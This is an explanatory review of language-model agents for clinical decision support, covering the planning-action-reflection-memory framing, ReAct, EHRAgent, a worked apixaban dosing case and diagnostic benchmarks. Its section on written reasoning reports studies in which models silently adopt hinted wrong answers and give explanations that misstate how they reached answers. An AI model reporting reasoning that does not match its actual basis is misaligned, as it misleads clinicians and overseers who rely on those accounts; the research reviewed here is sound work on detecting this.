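# Language-model agents for clinical decision support: planning, action, reflection, memory and their safety

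## What is a clinical decision support agent?

A clinical decision support agent is software that runs a large language model in a loop to help a clinician make a decision about a particular patient. A large language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that produces text in response to text. In an agent, the model can write requests for action, such as a search of the patient's record. The surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result, and the model then writes either another request or its final answer. Clinical decision support is an older and broader term for any software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or advice for a decision. For most of its history, this software did not use language models.

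According to *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, biomedical writers often confuse agents with predictive models, rule-based support and chat interfaces. The four are easiest to tell apart when taken roughly in the order they appeared.

### From alerts to agents

Early decision support software followed rules that experts wrote by hand. For example, if a patient takes warfarin, a drug that slows clotting, and the doctor orders an antibiotic that interacts with it, the software shows a warning. Anyone can read and check such a rule. But *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) notes that these systems struggled as clinical data grew in volume and variety.

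Risk models came next. They learn statistical patterns from past patients, instead of following written rules, and return a score for the current patient. The Epic Sepsis Model, a well-known example, estimates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Such models can go wrong when conditions change. Xu, Ko and Kvedar (2026) report in *AI agents in clinical practice* that the Epic model's alerts rose by 43% across 24 hospitals within three weeks of the first COVID-19 case. Later models could read scans and free text as well as numbers, but most still did one task at a time. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* likewise criticizes the earlier tools for supporting isolated actions and leaving the multi-step reasoning to the clinician.

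ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made a third kind of system familiar. A clinician types a question, and the model answers once, using what it learned in training and what the clinician typed.

Software tools differ in how they handle a request such as "optimize anticoagulation for this patient", an example from Dinc and Ardic. Suppose the patient has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can cause clots and strokes, and already takes a blood thinner. A rule-based alert does nothing, because it only fires when someone orders a conflicting drug. A risk model returns a probability of bleeding. A chat model summarizes how doctors choose blood thinners, but it has no access to the patient's latest kidney test unless the clinician pastes it in.

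An agent starts by requesting the medication list, where it finds a recently added painkiller that can increase bleeding. It then requests the kidney results. The newest is eight months old, so the agent searches for a more recent test, finds none, records the gap and continues. It retrieves the relevant guideline, calculates the patient's stroke and bleeding scores, and drafts a recommendation that includes a monitoring schedule and a note that someone should repeat the kidney test. The model selected the extra search in response to the old result, rather than following a branch that a programmer had written for that case.

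This flexibility makes an agent's work harder to inspect. Kantor (2026) points out in *Agentic artificial intelligence in medicine and biomedical research* that a chatbot's reply comes from a single run of the model, whereas an agent's output may rest on dozens to thousands of runs, most of which the user never sees.

### Records, tools and guidelines

The patient record, or electronic health record (EHR), holds a patient's notes, results, diagnoses and orders. Some of it is structured, such as a potassium result with a value, a unit and a date. Much of the rest is prose that different clinicians wrote over many years, often in shorthand. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient whose primary care doctor recorded forgetfulness ten years ago, whose neurologist recorded getting lost five years later, and whose psychiatrist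 recorded apathy three years after that. Each note is weak evidence on its own, so an agent that supports a diagnosis of dementia has to find all three and put them in order.

Software usually accesses the patient record through an application programming interface (API), a set of rules by which one program requests data or actions from another. FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is the standard format and interface for patient records. It divides a record into units such as observations, conditions and medication requests, so a program can request all of a patient's kidney test results since January in much the same way at any hospital that supports FHIR. If the hospital permits it, a program can also use FHIR to write to the record, for instance to enter an order.

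The language model does this indirectly, by producing a tool call, which is a structured request to an outside program such as a record search, a calculator or an order form. Kantor calls the software around the model the "harness". It manages permissions, runs the tool, logs what happened and puts the result into the model's context window, the limited amount of text that the model can process at once. A hospital that wants to stop an agent from ordering drugs can therefore withhold the ordering tool, which is a firmer barrier than an instruction in plain English. Tools can also catch some of the model's mistakes. A calculator always gives the same risk score for the same inputs, while a language model may not.

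The software retrieves guidelines by searching a collection of documents for relevant passages and inserting them into the context window, so the model need not rely only on what it learned in training. Kantor warns that retrieval improves the factual basis of an answer but does not guarantee it, because the search may miss the right passage or rank a poor source first, the guideline may be out of date, and the model may misread a good guideline.

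### Planning, action, reflection and memory

Writers on agents commonly divide what an agent does into four parts, which are planning, action, reflection and memory. Dinc and Ardic apply these to clinical work under the acronym PARM in their July 2026 Viewpoint, the source of the anticoagulation request above.

Planning means breaking a clinical goal into steps and choosing their order. If a clinician asks for an evaluation of possible acute coronary syndrome (a sudden reduction in blood flow to the heart), the agent has to work out which tests come first and how each result would change the plan.

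Action means carrying out those steps with tools. For a patient with new atrial fibrillation, the agent might retrieve the medication history and kidney results, then calculate a stroke risk score that assigns points for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes, previous stroke, vascular disease, age and sex. The now common pattern of alternating such actions with written reasoning comes from ReAct, a 2022 method.

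In reflection, the agent checks and revises its own output or earlier steps. In the Viewpoint's example, a 72-year-old has chest pain, raised troponin (a protein that damaged heart muscle releases) and an unclear heart tracing. Before settling on a diagnosis of heart attack, the agent notes that the record has no result for D-dimer, a blood test that helps rule out a clot in the lungs, and flags the conflicting findings for a clinician.

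Memory lets the agent store information and retrieve it later. An agent that follows a patient on warfarin can compare each new clotting test with earlier ones and detect a run of low values, which may mean the patient is missing doses. This persistent memory differs from the context window, which starts afresh each time the model runs.

Dinc and Ardic stretch "reflection" to include monitoring how often clinicians override the software's alerts and tracking its performance across patient groups after a hospital has installed it. Hospital staff could do both from a log file, even for an agent that never checks its own work. A buyer who hears that a product "has reflection" should ask whether the vendor means that the agent checks its own work or that its alerts and performance are monitored.

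Dinc and Ardic present PARM as a way of sorting ideas, calling it an "analytical lens". They state that no controlled trial has compared agent-based with traditional decision support under the framework, and they describe their clinical cases as illustrations, not systems in use. The article therefore provides vocabulary but no evidence that an agent with all four parts gives better advice than one with two. Dinc and Ardic disclose that Dinc is president of the INVAMED Medical Innovation Institute in New York, that Ardic is retired and consults as a volunteer for Med-International UK Health Agency Ltd. in Nuneaton, and that the work had no external funding.

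One of the two authors has since shortened the list. In a short narrative review from November 2026, Ardic (2026) defines clinical agents by goal-directed planning, interaction with tools and adapting actions to intermediate results. He writes that memory may support these functions but that not every agent needs it. That seems right, because the anticoagulation agent above could finish its task without storing anything for next time. He also classes human oversight as a safeguard for deployment, not a capability of the agent. This matters in practice because a clinician's review depends on staffing, time and attention, which the software does not provide.

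### Advice, execution and fixed workflows

Whether an agent recommends or executes matters more for safety than how many components it has. If an agent reads the record and suggests a lower dose, a clinician can ignore the suggestion, but if it submits the new dose as an order, it has acted on the patient's care. Many systems fall in between. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Healthcare AI agents, explained*, that agents differ from chatbots because "they take some action". His examples include "teeing up an order", which leaves the signature to a doctor. Dinc and Ardic report that current applications mostly gather information and prepare work, while people keep the final decision. They want explicit limits on anything beyond that, an approach they call bounded autonomy.

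An agent also differs from a fixed workflow that includes a model, because in an agent the model's output determines the next step. A hospital might run a program that collects each morning's laboratory results, sends them to a language model for a summary and posts the summary in the chart. This is a fixed workflow, since a programmer set the sequence in advance and the model's output can't change it. Fixed workflows are easier to test because every run follows the same steps, and they may well be the better choice for routine jobs.

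Research papers often do not follow this distinction. In their survey of 223 studies, Xu and colleagues exclude static prediction and single-turn question answering, but count a system as agentic if it has any one of four properties: steps whose outputs influence later steps, dynamic use of tools, some retained state or memory, or coordination among several roles. A fairly rigid pipeline can meet that standard. MedAgents, for example, has several copies of a language model play medical specialists who discuss a case over multiple rounds. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (Vatsal, Dubey and Singh, 2026) rates MedAgents as having neither planning nor action, because its scheme does not count a fixed workflow as planning or text output as action.

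### What the research covers and lacks

Vatsal and colleagues applied that scheme to 49 papers from October 2023 to June 2025, selected from a pool of 137. Their taxonomy has seven dimensions (cognitive capabilities, knowledge management, interaction patterns, adaptation and learning, safety and ethics, framework typology, and core tasks), divided into 29 narrower features. For each paper, they judged whether the system implemented each feature fully, partly or not at all. The table shows the share of papers at each level for a selection of features. Where they published only two of the three shares, the third is 100% minus their sum.

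| Feature | Full | Partial | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of external knowledge, such as guidelines | 76% | 2% | 22% |
| Documentation and record analysis | 45% | 24% | 31% |
| Action through tools | 41% | 8% | 51% |
| Memory beyond the context window | 33% | 49% | 18% |
| Treatment planning and prescription | 20% | 20% | 59% |
| Human approval or redirection during a run | 12% | 2% | 86% |
| Safety guardrails | 6% | 29% | 65% |
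| Activation by an outside event, such as a new result | 6% | 2% | 92% |
| Detection of drift in data or performance | 0% | 2% | 98% |

About half of these "agents" produced only text, and about 45% had no planning as the rubric defines it. The typical system looks up medical knowledge and has several models exchange messages about it. Most (82%) used a multi-agent design, and 57% fully implemented medical question answering or decision support. Far fewer had the features a hospital would need. Only 4% had robust recovery from errors, and 86% showed no explicit mapping to laws or standards.

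These percentages describe papers and should be interpreted cautiously. Vatsal and colleagues call their labels decision aids, not hard thresholds, and they deliberately excluded production systems. The sample also includes drug discovery and clinical trial design, where a bedside approval step would make little sense. It ends in June 2025, so it does not show what newer models can do. Still, the missing features depend mostly on engineering and governance, so a stronger model would not supply them by itself.

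### Where health systems use agents

Surveys of adoption in 2026 differ widely, largely because they count different things. In a survey of executives at US provider organisations by the Health Management Academy and Microsoft, which sells AI agents, 43% were piloting or testing the technology, but only 3% had agents in live workflows and a third had no plans to explore them within one to two years (Becker's Hospital Review, *43% of healthcare leaders piloting agentic AI*). The consultancy Deloitte surveyed 100 technology executives, half of them from health plans, and found 61% "building or implementing" agentic AI (Becker's Hospital Review, *85% of healthcare leaders plan to boost agentic AI investment*). Deloitte's category includes projects that no patient or clinician has yet encountered, so the 3% figure is a better indication of actual use.

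Most of that use is administrative. At Intermountain Health, a system of 33 hospitals based in Salt Lake City, an agent sorts incoming IT support tickets. Executives there told Becker's Hospital Review that it had handled more than 150,000 incidents in five months and saved an estimated 20,000 staff hours. Other Intermountain agents answer staff questions about human resources, adjust job advertisements, check clinical documentation against insurers' requirements and reschedule appointments. A misrouted IT ticket wastes an hour of someone's time, which partly explains why hospitals started with administrative work.

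Agents are used much less for clinical work. An information services executive at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago told the same publication that high-stakes clinical workflows were "still in the first inning", and Mass General Brigham's chief information and digital officer said the organization had not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents. HonorHealth in Arizona had gone somewhat further, using agents for follow-up after discharge and for testing before surgery, but only in the departments that first tried them.

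Hospitals have little published evidence to justify adopting these agents quickly. The July 2026 evidence map by Xu and colleagues lists 29 agents, from billing assistants to diagnostic systems, and grades the evidence for each on a four-step scale. Twenty have the lowest grade, which means no peer-reviewed evaluation, and nine have the next, which covers early observation, simulation and bench tests. None reached the top two grades, which cover prospective studies of clinical impact and trials with patient-relevant outcomes. In October 2026, technology leaders at Mass General Brigham, Reid Health and other health systems still named uses of AI that they would not deploy, as Bruce (2026) reported in *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy*.

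## How does the loop of reasoning and acting work?

By 2022, language models could reason in writing and choose actions, but researchers had mostly studied the two abilities separately. With chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. It works only from its training and the question, so if it invents a fact early on, nothing outside the model corrects it. Other systems had a model choose actions, such as opening a web page, without writing any reasoning about the goal. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) combined reasoning and acting in one loop. *A Survey of LLM-based Agents in Medicine* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes how medical researchers soon adopted it.

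### Thoughts as actions

ReAct starts from a standard description of an agent. At step t, the agent has a context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), where each o is an observation (something the environment returned) and each a is an action. A policy π(aₜ | cₜ) gives the probability of each possible next action in that context. Here the language model is the policy.

Ordinarily, an agent chooses each action from a set A of moves that the environment can carry out, such as a search. ReAct enlarges this set to Â = A ∪ L, where L is the set of all possible pieces of text, so the agent can choose from either set. Yao and colleagues call an action from L a thought. A thought produces no observation and changes only the context, which becomes cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ), the old context plus the new thought. This can help because what the model writes next depends on its context. For example, after the thought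 "this kidney result is a year old, so look for a newer one", the model is more likely to search for a newer result. When the agent takes an action from A, the software also adds the resulting observation to the context, and the model can use it at the next step.

Yao and colleagues tested the method on four tasks, none of them medical. HotpotQA consists of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia passage, and in Fever the model judges whether Wikipedia supports or refutes a claim. ALFWorld is a text game about household chores, and WebShop is a simulated shopping site. The researchers used Google's PaLM-540B, which learned the format from a few worked examples in its prompt. For comparison, they deleted the actions from these examples to make a reasoning-only version, and deleted the thoughts to make an acting-only one.

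| Method | HotpotQA (exact match) | Fever (accuracy) | ALFWorld (success) | WebShop (success) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 29.4% | 56.3% | not tested | not tested |
| Acting only | 25.7% | 58.9% | 45% | 30.1% |
| ReAct | 27.4% | 60.9% | 71% | 40.0% |

ReAct beat acting alone on all four tasks, but on HotpotQA it did slightly worse than reasoning alone. The ALFWorld figures come from each method's best of six prompts, so they are higher than the typical result. ReAct averaged 57% over the six.

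The researchers then read 200 HotpotQA runs by hand, half from ReAct and half from reasoning alone, to find out why the methods failed. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures of reasoning alone and none of ReAct's, though 50 failed runs per method are too few to show that ReAct never invents facts. But ReAct made more errors of reasoning, which accounted for 47% of its failures, compared with 16% for reasoning alone. One frequent error was repeating the same thoughts and actions without making progress. Another 23% of ReAct's failures followed a search that returned nothing useful.

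*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) tested ReAct on household tasks and attributed its performance to the close similarity between the worked examples and the task, not to the alternation of thoughts and actions. Small changes to the examples, such as replacing words with synonyms, could lower performance.

### Built-in tool calls and trained reasoning

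Today's agents no longer need those worked examples. In the original method, the model imitated a text format, and the software had to extract the action from the text. Now the software gives the model a machine-readable description of each tool, and current models can produce tool calls in a fixed structure.

The code for the loop can be short. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents on patient records, uses a loop of about 300 lines of Python. At each turn, the model receives the task, the full history of the run and the descriptions of 14 tools. It may write some reasoning before it returns one or more tool calls. If a response contains no tool call, the software treats it as the final answer. The standing instructions are six general guidelines, such as retrieving patient data before making clinical decisions.

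Much of the remaining code deals with runs that go wrong. If a tool fails, the software passes the error message to the model, which can then try something else. The software cuts off any result longer than 10,000 characters and suggests a narrower search, for instance by date. It also ends a run when the same call returns the same output five times in a row or when 15 steps pass without a new call, evidently because the repetition seen in ReAct is still a problem.

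Training has changed the reasoning as well. In their survey of agentic reasoning, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) write the policy of a modern agent as a product of two parts:

π(zₜ, aₜ | hₜ) = π_reason(zₜ | hₜ) · π_exec(aₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

Here hₜ is the history up to step t, zₜ is the reasoning and aₜ is the action. The first factor is the probability of the reasoning given the history, and the second is the probability of the action given both the history and that reasoning. ReAct obtained this behavior without changing the model's parameters. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the parameters to make rewarded outputs more likely. In one widely used method, group relative policy optimization, the model produces several outputs for the same prompt, and training favors those that score better than the rest of the group. If the reward depends only on a correct result, training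 does not check whether the reasoning accurately describes how the model reached that result.

### The loop on a patient record

Liu and colleagues describe each *PhysicianBench* task as a partially observable Markov decision process. This is a standard mathematical model of an agent that acts without seeing the full state of its environment.

S is the set of possible states. A state, sₜ, is everything in the patient record at turn t, together with any orders or files that the agent has created. A is the set of actions, which are the 14 tools. Some are read actions, such as searching for laboratory results, and others are write actions, such as creating a medication order. Only write actions change the state. The transition function T gives the next state from the current state and action, sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ). O is the set of possible observations, such as search results and confirmations, and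 Ω is the rule that determines which observation the agent receives. I is the instruction, which names the patient, the date and the task. C is a list of checkpoints for grading the run afterwards.

At turn t, the agent chooses aₜ based on I and the observations so far, o₁ to oₜ₋₁, and then receives oₜ. The run stops when the agent gives a final response or reaches a maximum number of steps, which Liu and colleagues set at 100.

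The agent sees only the parts of the state sₜ that its searches return, much as a doctor who opens a chart sees one screen at a time. If a result is missing, either nobody did the test or the agent searched in the wrong place.

The model also simplifies how a hospital works. In *PhysicianBench* only the agent changes the record, whereas on a ward a laboratory may post a new result halfway through a run. The state is also the patient's record rather than the patient's current condition, so if nobody has weighed the patient for two years, even a perfect search will return a two-year-old weight.

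### A worked case: choosing a dose of apixaban

In an invented example, an 82-year-old woman who weighs 72 kg has atrial fibrillation. Her doctor wants to start apixaban, a blood thinner, and asks an agent for the dose. Her record contains two results for creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. The older result is 1.1 mg/dL, and the latest is 1.7 mg/dL.

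The drug's US label, the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* (last revised April 2025), recommends 5 mg twice daily for most patients with atrial fibrillation that does not involve a heart valve problem. The dose falls to 2.5 mg twice daily if at least two of three conditions apply: age 80 or over, weight 60 kg or less, and creatinine 1.5 mg/dL or more. EMA, the European Union's medicines regulator, publishes the same rule and also gives the creatinine threshold as 133 micromoles per liter.

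This patient meets the age condition but not the weight condition, so her dose depends on her creatinine. Based on the old result, she meets one condition and should take 5 mg, but based on the latest, she meets two and should take 2.5 mg. The table shows a run in which the agent gets this right, with 5 October 2026 as the current date.

| Step | Written reasoning | Tool call | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
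| 1 | The dose depends on age, weight and creatinine. Start with age. | Search patient details | Female, 82 |
| 2 | Confirm why she needs the drug. | Search conditions | Atrial fibrillation; no valve disease or artificial valve listed |
| 3 | Check for drugs that interact with apixaban. | Search active medication orders | Bisoprolol, ramipril |
| 4 | Find a recent weight. | Search vital signs | 72 kg, 28 September 2026 |
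| 5 | A clinic note may mention her kidney function. | Search clinical notes | Cardiology note: creatinine 1.1 mg/dL, measured 12 August 2025 |
| 6 | Only age counts so far. This creatinine is almost 14 months old, and 1.5 or more would halve the dose. Look for a newer one. | Search laboratory results for creatinine (code 2160-0) after 12 August 2025 | 1.7 mg/dL, 1 October 2026 |
| 7 | Age and creatinine meet the rule; weight does not. Two of three hold. | None | Run ends |

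The final answer recommends 2.5 mg twice daily and lists the three values with their dates. It also mentions the rise in creatinine from 1.1 to 1.7, because a doctor may want to know why her kidney function has worsened before choosing any dose.

In the formal model, the value 1.7 was part of the state from the beginning, but the agent did not observe it until step 6. A run that stopped after step 5 would have recommended twice the correct dose. Every tool call in this run was a read action, so the record did not change. If the hospital had given the agent an ordering tool, step 7 could have been a write action that placed the order.

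The dosing rule depends on steps 2 and 3. The two-of-three test applies to atrial fibrillation, and the label sets different doses for treating blood clots. For some interacting drugs, including the antifungal ketoconazole, the label recommends halving a 5 mg dose. A patient already on 2.5 mg should avoid the combination. An agent that applied the halving rule twice would arrive at 1.25 mg, which the label does not recommend.

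### EHRAgent: writing code to read the record

A model can compare two creatinine results directly in its context window, but not every row of a large database. MIMIC-III, a research collection of hospital records, holds data on about 46,000 patients in 26 tables. *EHRAgent* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2024), an early clinical agent derived from ReAct, had the model write a program to search the tables instead.

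EHRAgent first receives a clinician's question and a description of the tables and their columns. The model uses this description to work out where the information is likely to be. For a question about aspirin, for example, it should identify the prescriptions table and the column of drug names. The software then searches a store of solved questions for the four with the most similar wording and adds their solutions to the prompt as examples. With these, the model writes a short Python program.

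A separate component runs the program and returns a result or an error. After an error, the software passes the error's type, message and location to a language model, which suggests a likely cause, and EHRAgent revises the program. Shi and colleagues call this "rubber duck" debugging, after programmers' habit of explaining a fault aloud to a toy duck. The loop ends when the model writes a stop word or after ten steps.

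EHRAgent, using GPT-4 (version 0613, from 2023), correctly answered 59.0% of questions on MIMIC-III, 53.1% on eICU (a database of intensive care records) and 69.7% on TREQS (a third set of record questions). ReAct, with the same model, table descriptions, tools and initial examples, scored 10.4%, 33.3% and 29.2%. When the researchers replaced EHRAgent's code with plans in ordinary language, its MIMIC-III score fell to 24.6%. When they instead removed the step that works out where the information is, the score fell to 33.7%, so finding the right table was much of the difficulty.

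Code has its own weakness, which is that a program can run without error and still return a wrong answer. On MIMIC-III, EHRAgent produced a program that ran for 85.9% of questions but answered only 59.0% correctly, so for about 27% of questions the program ran and the answer was wrong. In the apixaban case, a program might sort the creatinine results by date and take the first instead of the last. It would return 1.1 without an error message, and the debugging step would have nothing to correct. Shi and colleagues write that in clinical settings, admitting failure is generally better than giving an incorrect answer.

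### What the written reasoning reveals

The reasoning column in the apixaban table may not show how the model chose the dose. The model might have learned that very old women with atrial fibrillation often take 2.5 mg, chosen that dose at the start, and then written out the creatinine rule to match. The text and the dose would both be correct, but the next 82-year-old woman, with a creatinine of 1.1, might also get 2.5 mg, which would be too little.

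Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it correctly describes what caused the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives four requirements for this. Each step must matter, so that reversing it could change the answer. The answer must depend on the written steps and not on some other cause. The text must include every critical cause, though it need not describe every internal calculation. The reasoning should also be sound by the standards of the field, but this requirement is less strict because a model may faithfully report bad reasoning.

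Models' explanations of their reasoning often don't match how they reached their answers. In one study that Barez and colleagues review, researchers put a suggested answer in the prompt. The models usually adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another example, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by a kind of lookup for sums of roughly that size. When researchers asked how it got the answer, it described the standard method of carrying the one.

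Medical AI researchers nevertheless rely on chain-of-thought text. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought from 2024 and 2025. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 (40%) made claims that depend on the reasoning being faithful, compared with about 22% of papers overall. The 40% is a rough estimate because the medical sample is small and GPT-4o did the classification.

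The most direct medical test comes from *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), which gave 100 medical exam questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded. The researchers blanked out one step of the written reasoning at a time and ran the model again. Removing a step changed the answer for only about 10% of the steps. The other steps may still have mattered, because if two steps contain the same clue, removing either one may have no effect, although removing both would.

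Afolabi and colleagues also report that removing steps improved answers more often than it harmed them. They compare the share of removals that rescued a wrong answer with the share that spoiled a right one. But ChatGPT-5 answered only eight of 100 questions incorrectly, so its rescue rate rests on very few cases, and for the other two models the difference could be due to chance. Average accuracy fell slightly for all three models when steps were missing.

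Their test of hints is more worrying. When the prompt suggested a wrong answer, ChatGPT-5 chose it 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two almost never did. Patient records are full of such hints, such as a referral letter that already names a diagnosis. An agent might adopt the letter's diagnosis and present it as its own reading of the test results.

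A correct answer doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation either. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested models on 150 medical exam questions and found that explanations of correct answers were often less faithful than explanations of incorrect ones.

Some researchers think the usual tests make models' reasoning look less faithful than it is. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, so checking the text for the hint can mislead. Its experiments used small models and general knowledge questions. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites some evidence that training helps. In one comparison, models trained to reason were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though the study tested only one type of hint. The question remains open in medicine, where *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language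 models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in the field and notes that the study by Afolabi and colleagues was small and used only multiple-choice questions. Exam questions also involve no searching, so these results may not apply to an agent that works through a patient record.

The software's log records which searches the agent ran and what they returned, so it is better evidence of what the agent did than the model's written reasoning. In the apixaban case, a reviewer can confirm from the log that the agent retrieved the result of 1.7. The written reasoning is still worth reading because it may expose a mistake, such as a misread date, and Barez and colleagues recommend keeping it for communication and monitoring. But neither the log nor the reasoning proves that the 1.7 determined the dose.

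To test that, hospital staff could copy the case into a test system, change the latest creatinine from 1.7 to 1.1 and run the agent again several times, because its output may vary. If it now recommends 5 mg, the creatinine result made the difference, but if it still recommends 2.5 mg, something else led to that dose.

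## How do clinical agents plan, and does planning improve their decisions?

The agent in the apixaban example could finish in a single run because the record already held every value it needed. Diagnosis often takes longer because a doctor needs the result of one test to choose the next. An agent that supports this work has to choose which tests to order, in what sequence, and decide when it has enough evidence to stop. Doctors call it premature closure when someone stops too soon, before looking for evidence that could overturn the favored diagnosis.

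In formal terms, a planner relies on a belief, which is a probability for each condition that the patient might have. Zhi, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinventing Clinical Dialogue*, write the update of this belief as:

bₜ(s′) ∝ Z(oₜ | s′, aₜ₋₁) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, aₜ₋₁) · bₜ₋₁(s)

Here bₜ₋₁(s) is the earlier probability that the patient was in state s. T is the chance that the patient has since moved from s to s′, and Z is the chance of seeing result oₜ in a patient in state s′ after action aₜ₋₁, such as a blood test. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to scale the probabilities until they add up to 1. T hardly matters if a result comes back in minutes, but if it takes two days, the patient may have improved or worsened, and the agent has to allow for that as well as for the result. Language models don't normally calculate any of this. Many agents instead write a list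 of likely diagnoses as a rough substitute.

### Three ways to plan

*Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional man with headaches who may have a pheochromocytoma, a rare tumor that releases adrenaline-like hormones. One test for it measures hormone by-products in all the urine he passes in 24 hours, so the result can't arrive before the next day.

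An agent that chooses one step at a time, as in ReAct, orders the urine test because it looks like the best next action. In their survey of agentic reasoning, Liu and colleagues call this kind of choice greedy, since the agent does not compare whole sequences of steps. It works well when results come back quickly, because each result can change the next choice and the agent has no earlier plan to revise. When the wait is long, the agent has nothing to observe after placing the order, so it must either end the run or give an opinion without the result. If the laboratory reports the next day, other software has to restart the agent and give it the reason for the test. Few of the research systems that Vatsal and colleagues reviewed could start in response to such an event.

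An agent can instead write a plan first and revise it as results arrive. The plan for the man with headaches includes the hormone tests, a scan of the abdomen if they suggest a tumor, referral to a hormone specialist and a surgeon if the diagnosis holds, and a follow-up visit in one to two weeks. If the software saves this plan, the agent can still use it when the results arrive, and a clinician can check it before anyone acts on it. The agent can also compare several plans. In tree-of-thought prompting, the model explores several branches, estimates how promising each one is and returns to an earlier point if a branch fails. Sim and Chen (2025), in *Critique of impure reason*, consider this method relevant to diagnosis and clinical planning. The model can return to an earlier point only before anyone acts, because procedures such as biopsies can't be undone. Written plans also go out of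 date. If the man develops chest pain on the second day, the agent needs a signal that the first day's plan no longer fits.

A guideline encoded as fixed steps can specify when to wait and what to do next. For example, a raised hormone level can lead to a scan, and a missing result can lead to a reminder after three days. Hospital staff can test every branch in advance. But the program has no branch for situations that its programmers did not foresee, such as a patient whose two diseases have conflicting guidelines. *MedGuideX* (2026) tries to combine fixed programs and language models by training a model on the decision logic of executable guidelines. The model may be more flexible than a program, but the same input is no longer certain to lead to the same step.

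None of the experiments below compares a fixed guideline pathway with the other two methods. The argument for a fixed pathway is based on how easily a hospital can test it, not on measured accuracy.

### Stopping too early on abdominal pain

In *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) ran an early large test of planning, using the records of 2,400 people who had come to the emergency department of a Boston hospital with abdominal pain. Each had appendicitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel) or pancreatitis (an inflamed pancreas). The models received the history of the illness and had to request the physical examination, laboratory tests and scans before giving a diagnosis. For comparison, the researchers also gave the models all the relevant information at once. Data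 agreements ruled out commercial services such as GPT-4, so the study tested models from the 2023 Llama 2 family.

| Model | Accuracy with all information provided | Accuracy when the model requests information |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 58.8% | 45.5% |
| OASST | 67.8% | 54.9% |
| WizardLM | 65.1% | 53.9% |

Accuracy fell by 11 to 13 percentage points when the models had to gather the information themselves, probably in part because they settled on a diagnosis too early (premature closure). WizardLM requested a physical examination in only 64% of cases. OASST often skipped pancreatic enzyme tests, the key blood tests for pancreatitis, and diagnosed only 44% of pancreatitis cases correctly.

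Poor planning accounts for only part of the failure, however. Four hospital doctors diagnosed 80 of the patients with all the information in front of them. The German residents averaged 87.5%, and a more senior American doctor scored 92.5%. On the same cases, the models scored 16 to 25 points lower than the doctors, even though they were also given all the information. The models also misread simple results, a problem that ordering more tests would not have helped much. When the researchers supplied a test value with its normal range, Llama 2 Chat recognized a low value as low only 26.5% of the time.

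The benchmark also returns any result in the record at once, so an agent never has to wait for a test. Hager and colleagues kept only the first value of each laboratory test to represent the patient before treatment, so an agent cannot repeat a test a few hours later to see whether a value is rising.

### Newer agents at the same hospital

Newer models do much better on this kind of task. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, tested agents on 546 emergency admissions to the same hospital, covering the four abdominal conditions and eight others. They ran MIRA-v2, an agent that writes its reasoning and tool calls as text, with three models. They compared it with their own system, Decision2Care, which writes no reasoning. The table shows average accuracy over five runs for some of the diseases.

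| Disease (cases) | MIRA-v2, GPT-OSS-120B | MIRA-v2, GLM-5 | MIRA-v2, Claude Sonnet 5 | Decision2Care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis (148) | 98.6% | 98.5% | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| Cholecystitis (129) | 81.2% | 85.7% | 91.0% | 77.7% |
| Diverticulitis (54) | 90.7% | 93.7% | 95.6% | 88.1% |
| Pancreatitis (52) | 94.2% | 98.5% | 98.1% | 91.5% |
| Pneumonia (21) | 37.1% | 52.4% | 53.3% | 45.7% |
| All 12 diseases (546) | 86.1% | 89.9% | 91.7% | 86.5% |

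Case selection and scoring differ from those of 2024, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. Still, these differences are unlikely to explain a rise as large as that on pancreatitis, from 44% to more than 90%. In an earlier study, four physicians worked up 290 admissions from the set that supplied most of these cases and diagnosed 77.6% correctly. The pneumonia results show that the improvement is uneven, although 21 cases are too few for a precise estimate. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a larger benchmark of the same type, with 10,000 cases and 19 conditions.

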